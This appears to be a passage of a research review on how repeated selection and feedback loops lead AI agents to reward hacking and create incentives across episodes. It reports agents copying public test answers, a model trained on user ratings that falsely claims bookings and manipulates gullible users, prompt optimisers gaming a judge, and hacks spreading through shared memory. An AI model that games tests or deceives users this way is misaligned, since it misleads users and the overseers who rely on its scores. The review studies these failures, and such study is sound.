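More recent experiments use agents that can work for hours. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks. The task files included a public test set with its answers, but a second test set was hidden. After each round, an automated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

The agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%, usually by copying them or training on them. The paper's conclusion gives the count as 462. Models that did better on the hidden tests tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In a smaller trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the public test in all ten runs, while their accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%.

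The user's messages between rounds affected how soon the first exploit appeared. On average, it came in round 19.7 with mild encouragement, round 4.1 with insistent demands, and round 12.2 with outright abuse. Each average comes from only twelve runs.

This is good evidence that a loop can draw out behaviour that a single request might not, but poor evidence of planning. Copying the answers raises the score in the same round, so even a myopic call would favour it. In the smaller trial, GPT-5.4's first exploit came in round 1.4 on average, so it often needed no feedback.

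Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, hid shortcuts in the data. In one task, the same customers or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Seven agents repeatedly edited a solution and scored it until their time ran out. Two judge models classed 57% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, though Kimi's figure is low partly because it often logged no experiments. The study didn't compare these agents with ones that got a single attempt, so it can't show how much the loop contributed.

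Most of the agents recognized what they were doing. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time. They are therefore unlikely to have taken the shortcuts by accident, but an agent can knowingly take a shortcut only to improve its present score. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports hacks that involve several steps, which would be better evidence of planning if the early steps earned nothing by themselves.

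The two studies had different results on whether instructions help. Chen and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding any use of the public answers cut exploitation from 100% of runs to 8.3%. A gentler reminder that the answers belonged to a test set reduced it only to 75%. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule warning against the planted kinds of shortcut lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement. Asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference.

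One possible reason is that copying an answer file is easy to recognise as the forbidden act, while relying on a customer's earlier records looks much like ordinary modelling. The larger effect was also measured over far fewer runs.

A feedback effect can cause harm even when no score is increasing. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, and the code became wordier in 75.5%. Better prompts reduced the initial structural problems by up to 62%, but the code still got worse with each round of changes because every new feature had to fit into the code the agent had already written.

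## When does repeated selection create incentives across episodes?

The contents of an agent's prompt usually disappear when its task ends, but developers may fine-tune a model on its best outputs, keep a prompt that scored well, or replace one model with another. What a system does in one task can then affect how it scores in later ones. Whether this creates a cross-episode incentive depends on which consequences the selection process responds to, and designers can misjudge which ones those are.

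### The episode that training responds to

"Two concepts of an 'episode'", a section of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is the unit designers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which an action's consequences can change the training updates. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span can't exceed six months, because no update responds to anything later. It may be far shorter than six months, and it may also be longer than the designers assume.

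The incentivized episode is defined by what training puts pressure on, so a trained model may still have aims that extend beyond it. Carlsmith also counts only consequences that occur before the update. Rewarding a model based on forecasts of long-run results therefore doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode, even though it can teach the model to pursue those results.

Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent, and that the designers call each day an episode. Agents that give end up with more reward overall, but Carlsmith explains that only some training algorithms favour giving as a result. Calling each day an episode therefore doesn't determine whether training creates incentives across days.

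### A game against one's previous move

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested several algorithms on a game of this kind, a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

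Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Each round is a separate episode, and the discount factor γ is zero, so the designers want the agent to defect. As in the button game, cooperating means giving up reward now to increase reward in a later episode.

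Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, almost always passed the test by learning to defect. If the agent cooperated in the previous round with probability p, its expected reward is p − 0.5 for defecting now and p − 1 for cooperating. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever p is, so the average update always favours it.

Carlsmith wonders whether good luck could change this result. An agent that starts a round after a cooperative move gets more reward than it expected, and training might reinforce whatever it does in that round, including cooperating. In the simple game, this doesn't favour cooperation on average, because a cooperative previous move adds 1 to the reward for either action and the agent draws its current move independently of the last one.

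### Why some myopic learners cooperate

A Q-learning agent instead keeps an estimate of each action's value, which in this experiment was the average reward that had followed the action so far. It takes the action with the higher estimate, except on 10% of steps, when it chooses at random. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating in most rounds, typically 80–90% of them, even with γ = 0.

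This happens because successive moves are correlated. An agent that has settled into cooperating usually cooperates again and gets a reward of 0. When it occasionally defects, it gets 0.5, which raises its estimate of the reward for defecting. Eventually that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defection gives a reward of −0.5 a round, so the estimate for defecting soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

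In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. For both actions to average −0.07, about 7% of cooperative moves must follow a defection, and about 43% of defections must follow a cooperative move. Since the agent switches equally often in each direction, it must cooperate in about 86% of rounds, which fits the observed range.

The agent cooperates because it mistakes the benefit of having cooperated last time for a benefit of cooperating now, not because it is planning for its successor. The result also needed a favourable start, in which the researchers gave each agent one invented memory of a bad defection and set the previous move to "cooperate". Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation could persist through runs of 50,000 steps.

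### Adding an outer loop

An outer loop can create an incentive across episodes even when the inner training is myopic. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the outer loop ranks them by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners trained with a discount factor of γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the outer loop acted frequently.

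Learners cooperate partly because their earlier moves affect their reward on the step when the outer loop ranks them. However, cooperation also appeared when the outer loop acted after every step. Suppose one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It gets 0.5 while the rest get 0, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. Soon both defectors get −0.5 because their previous moves were also defections. The outer loop then replaces them with cooperators, one at a time, and within a few steps all five cooperate again.

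To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the outer loop with one that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. A longer scoring period is therefore enough to create the incentive. The Q-learning runs show that correlation between moves can produce the same behaviour without a longer scoring period.

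The same thing happened in a prediction task. A model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for the first made the second easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training gave the intended predictions. With population-based training, models often made the first prediction worse, which made the later task easier.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which articles people would click on. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Adding an outer loop of population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At accuracies below about 60%, however, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and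 colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can strengthen them.

### Swapping contexts

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to occupy that copy gets the benefit. When the outer loop compares the learners, the cooperator has lost reward by cooperating and a rival has gained from it.

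Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and in the Q-learning experiment it left no runs that were mostly cooperative. Cooperation still reached about 20% when there were only ten learners and the outer loop acted after every step. In the news simulation, swapping made little difference to how much the readers changed. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable there because the copies had become too different, so behaviour that was good in one could be bad in another.

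The learners in these experiments were very small. For example, the policy trained by REINFORCE in the prisoner's dilemma had only one parameter. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on language models, so the experiments show that an outer loop can undo myopic training, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A test for repeated selection

The experiments suggest three questions to ask about any system that selects repeatedly.

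1. What persists after a selection? It could be the model's weights, a prompt, a file in shared memory or a change in the users.
2. Does it alter later inputs or the way the system scores later outputs?
3. How strongly do later results select for the behaviour that caused the change?

The third question can be made more precise. Suppose a behaviour lowers the current score by c and raises later scores by b in total. Let s be the share of that later gain that selection credits to whatever paid the cost, and assume the rest helps all competitors equally. Selection then favours the behaviour, roughly, when

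s × b > c.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the current round's reward by c = 0.5 and raises the next round's by b = 1. Training therefore favors cooperation only if s, the weight it gives to the next round's reward, is more than one half. REINFORCE with γ = 0 gives no credit for the next round, so s is zero. An outer loop that adds up rewards over many rounds brings s close to 1, and context swapping brings it back down.

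When outputs alter later inputs but s is close to zero, the system can drift without an incentive to do so. For example, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that quality, diversity and political lean all shifted when language models trained repeatedly on generated text. The original human data influenced whether a political bias grew, shrank or reversed.

Drift can do as much harm as an incentive, but the remedies differ. Context swapping, which reroutes the later benefits of a behaviour, should make that behaviour less common if selection favoured it for those benefits. Drift would continue, because the outputs would still change some learner's inputs. To address drift, a developer would have to keep the outputs out of later training data or keep adding fresh data from elsewhere.

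### Fine-tuning on the winners

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but the effects of selection persist once developers fine-tune the model on the winning responses, a method Lambert calls rejection sampling. The fine-tuned model then writes the next round of responses, and sometimes the prompts, and the developers train on the winners again.

If fine-tuning reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, then after k rounds of best-of-n selection the model would respond as if it were selecting the best of nᵏ drafts from the original model. If a share F of the original model's responses scores below some level, that share becomes Fⁿ after one round and F to the power n² after two. Five rounds with four drafts each would amount to choosing the best of 1,024 drafts, so a behavior too rare to matter in one selection could become standard.

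This form of selection is powerful, but it doesn't create a cross-episode incentive while the prompts and the scorer stay fixed. A response is kept only if it scores well in its own round. A round-one response that sacrificed points to help the model in round five would tend to be rejected, and it couldn't make round five easier anyway.

Incentives across episodes can arise when the model influences what it sees next. *non myopia stories* mentions a language model whose performance determines which documents it trains on later. Doing badly at first might lead to easier documents and so a better overall score. A model that repeatedly writes its own prompts could have a similar opportunity.

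### Leaving mistakes to correct later

A 2026 conjecture describes one way repeated selection might create incentives across episodes. Suppose a scorer gives extra credit for correcting an earlier error, and in some responses the model both makes small mistakes and corrects any earlier ones it finds. If the model's responses become part of later prompts, its mistakes give it more errors to correct.

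An invented example shows how such a habit could spread. At the start, a quarter of the responses are plain good answers, a quarter follow the habit of leaving and correcting mistakes, and half are poor. The scorer keeps 70% of the plain answers and 25% of the poor ones. It keeps 60% of the mistake-leaving responses when the prompt contains no error, and 90% when it does. Fine-tuning then makes each kind of response as common as it was among those kept. The first prompts contain no errors, but the new model writes the next ones and leaves errors in them as often as in its responses.

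| After round | Plain good answers | Leave and correct mistakes | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 51% | 45% | 5% |
| 6 | 49% | 51% | under 1% |

In the first round, the mistake-leaving habit does worse than plain answering, but it still becomes more common because the poor answers do worse than both. As the habit spreads, more errors appear in the prompts, and from the third round onward the scorer keeps more of the habit's responses than of the plain ones. If the model had begun with only plain answers and the mistake-leaving habit, the habit would have grown only if its initial share was more than a third.

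The example leaves out a competing response that corrects mistakes without adding any. If leaving a mistake lowers a response's chance of being kept by 10 percentage points, the scorer would keep 70% of these responses on clean prompts and 100% on flawed ones. They would do better than the mistake-leaving responses in every round and eventually replace them, and the mistakes would then disappear from the prompts. Every response that corrects mistakes benefits from them, regardless of which response left them, much as context swapping gives the benefits of cooperation to another learner. The cycle therefore rewards correcting mistakes, and it spreads leaving them only if the responses that correct mistakes also tend to leave them.

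An outer loop could directly reward leaving mistakes to correct later. Suppose developers train several models separately, each on prompts it wrote itself, and then keep the model with the best score in the final round. In that round, a model that always leaves and corrects mistakes would have 90% of its responses kept, compared with 70% for a model with no mistakes to correct. Developers would therefore keep the first model, even though it did worse in the first round.

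All of this is conjecture. It assumes that scorers value a correction more than a response that was right in the first place, and there is no direct evidence that any language model has learned to leave mistakes for this reason.

### Training on user ratings

User ratings are a more familiar way for results to carry over. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users. In each round, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

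Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking system failed, the model told users that it had made the booking. It also encouraged people to use drugs if they seemed to want permission. In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, and the model learned to recognise those users from notes about their character. It gave sensible advice about anger to a man described as independent, but when the notes described the same man as gullible, it told him that his wife needed to be more submissive.

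Neither remedy worked reliably. The harmful behavior persisted in the simulated therapy conversations even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly did not detect the problem.

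The experiment by Williams and colleagues is good evidence that repeated selection on ratings can teach manipulation, but not that it creates a cross-episode incentive. The chatbot gained from manipulating a user within the same conversation. The users' situations came from a separate model, so nothing the chatbot did in one round could make the next round's users easier to please. Williams and colleagues also tried optimizing over up to ten steps of a conversation and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better method would do.

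Because users come back, a chatbot that made them more dependent this month could get better ratings from them next month. If developers credit each rating only to the conversation that received it, training doesn't directly reward the earlier conversation for creating dependence, though dependence could still grow as a side effect. But if developers compare two chatbots over six months and keep the one with the happier users at the end, the comparison does reward creating dependence.

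### Prompts and memory that outlast a task

Selection can also accumulate in text while the weights stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for agents reviewing contracts. Another language model judged whether each agent's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The system found that this judge favoured certain phrases, so it instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not improve.

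In a more damaging case, a data-processing error labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, so a single scoring error would affect every later contract. These reports come from Wahi's own production systems and use small test sets and single-run pass rates, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

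A prompt persists and changes every later call, so it meets the first two conditions of the test. But Wahi's system keeps an edit only if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before, so it would reject an edit that lowered the pass rate now to allow a higher one later. The loop can still adapt to the judge's weaknesses over many rounds through edits that each pass this check.

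Persistent prompts also weaken the limits on best-of-n. As Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, those limits are relative to the model with its current prompt. If a new prompt raises the chance of a bad output from one in a million to one in a hundred, selecting from sixteen drafts can then multiply that higher chance by up to sixteen.

Shared memory allows a process closer to evolution, because strategies can spread from one model to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models that learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems. They then gave other models examples of code that passed this way as reference material for new tasks. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions,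 Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

The researchers also built chains in which each agent saw only passing code from the agent before it. To predict whether a rare hack would spread, they derived a growth factor,

R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it hacks when exactly one example is a hack, and u is the chance that it passes when none is. Suppose an agent sees five examples and θ is 0.1. If it passes 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and the hack dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out of the pool. If it passes only 25%, R is 2 and the hack initially doubles at each link. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several chains kept hacking after the original model had left.

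In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one kind of hack became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. A comment doesn't help code pass a test, but it may make the next agent more willing to copy the code. Repeated copying could therefore favour persuasive comments because of their effect on later episodes. The agents' weights never changed, and this process doesn't require any agent to care about its successors.

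That explanation fits the data, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Each agent might have added an explanation to code it found odd, which would be drift. Researchers could check by removing the comments before passing the code on and seeing whether the hack still spread as well. Hu and colleagues did find that code from a late link in the chain spread more readily through shared memory than code from the original model. They also found that separate reviewers blocked most hacks but rejected some honest solutions.

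### Choosing among models

Developers create an outer loop when they compare several models and keep one. Carlsmith gives the example of training 1,000 agents to play StarCraft, having each play 100 games, and keeping the one that does best in the last game. Selecting agents this way would favour one that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, even if the training within each game didn't.

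Carlsmith expects such pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from training updates, and considers the pressure from researchers' choices among algorithms weak enough to ignore when estimating the risk of schemers. *non myopia stories* leaves open whether developers' tuning is strong enough to produce far-sighted models. As with best-of-n, a single choice among eight independently trained models can make a trait at most eight times as likely, so a trait found in one model in a million would still be very rare.

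The limit weakens if each generation inherits from the last, for instance because developers train new models on the winner's outputs. Five generations of choosing one model from eight could multiply a trait's frequency by up to 8⁵, or 32,768. A six-month trial with real customers can also reward a model for changing its users, unlike a benchmark that developers run once in a sealed environment. If developers use the trial to choose a model, the incentivized episode for that choice is six months long, even if every answer took one step and the model trained with γ = 0.
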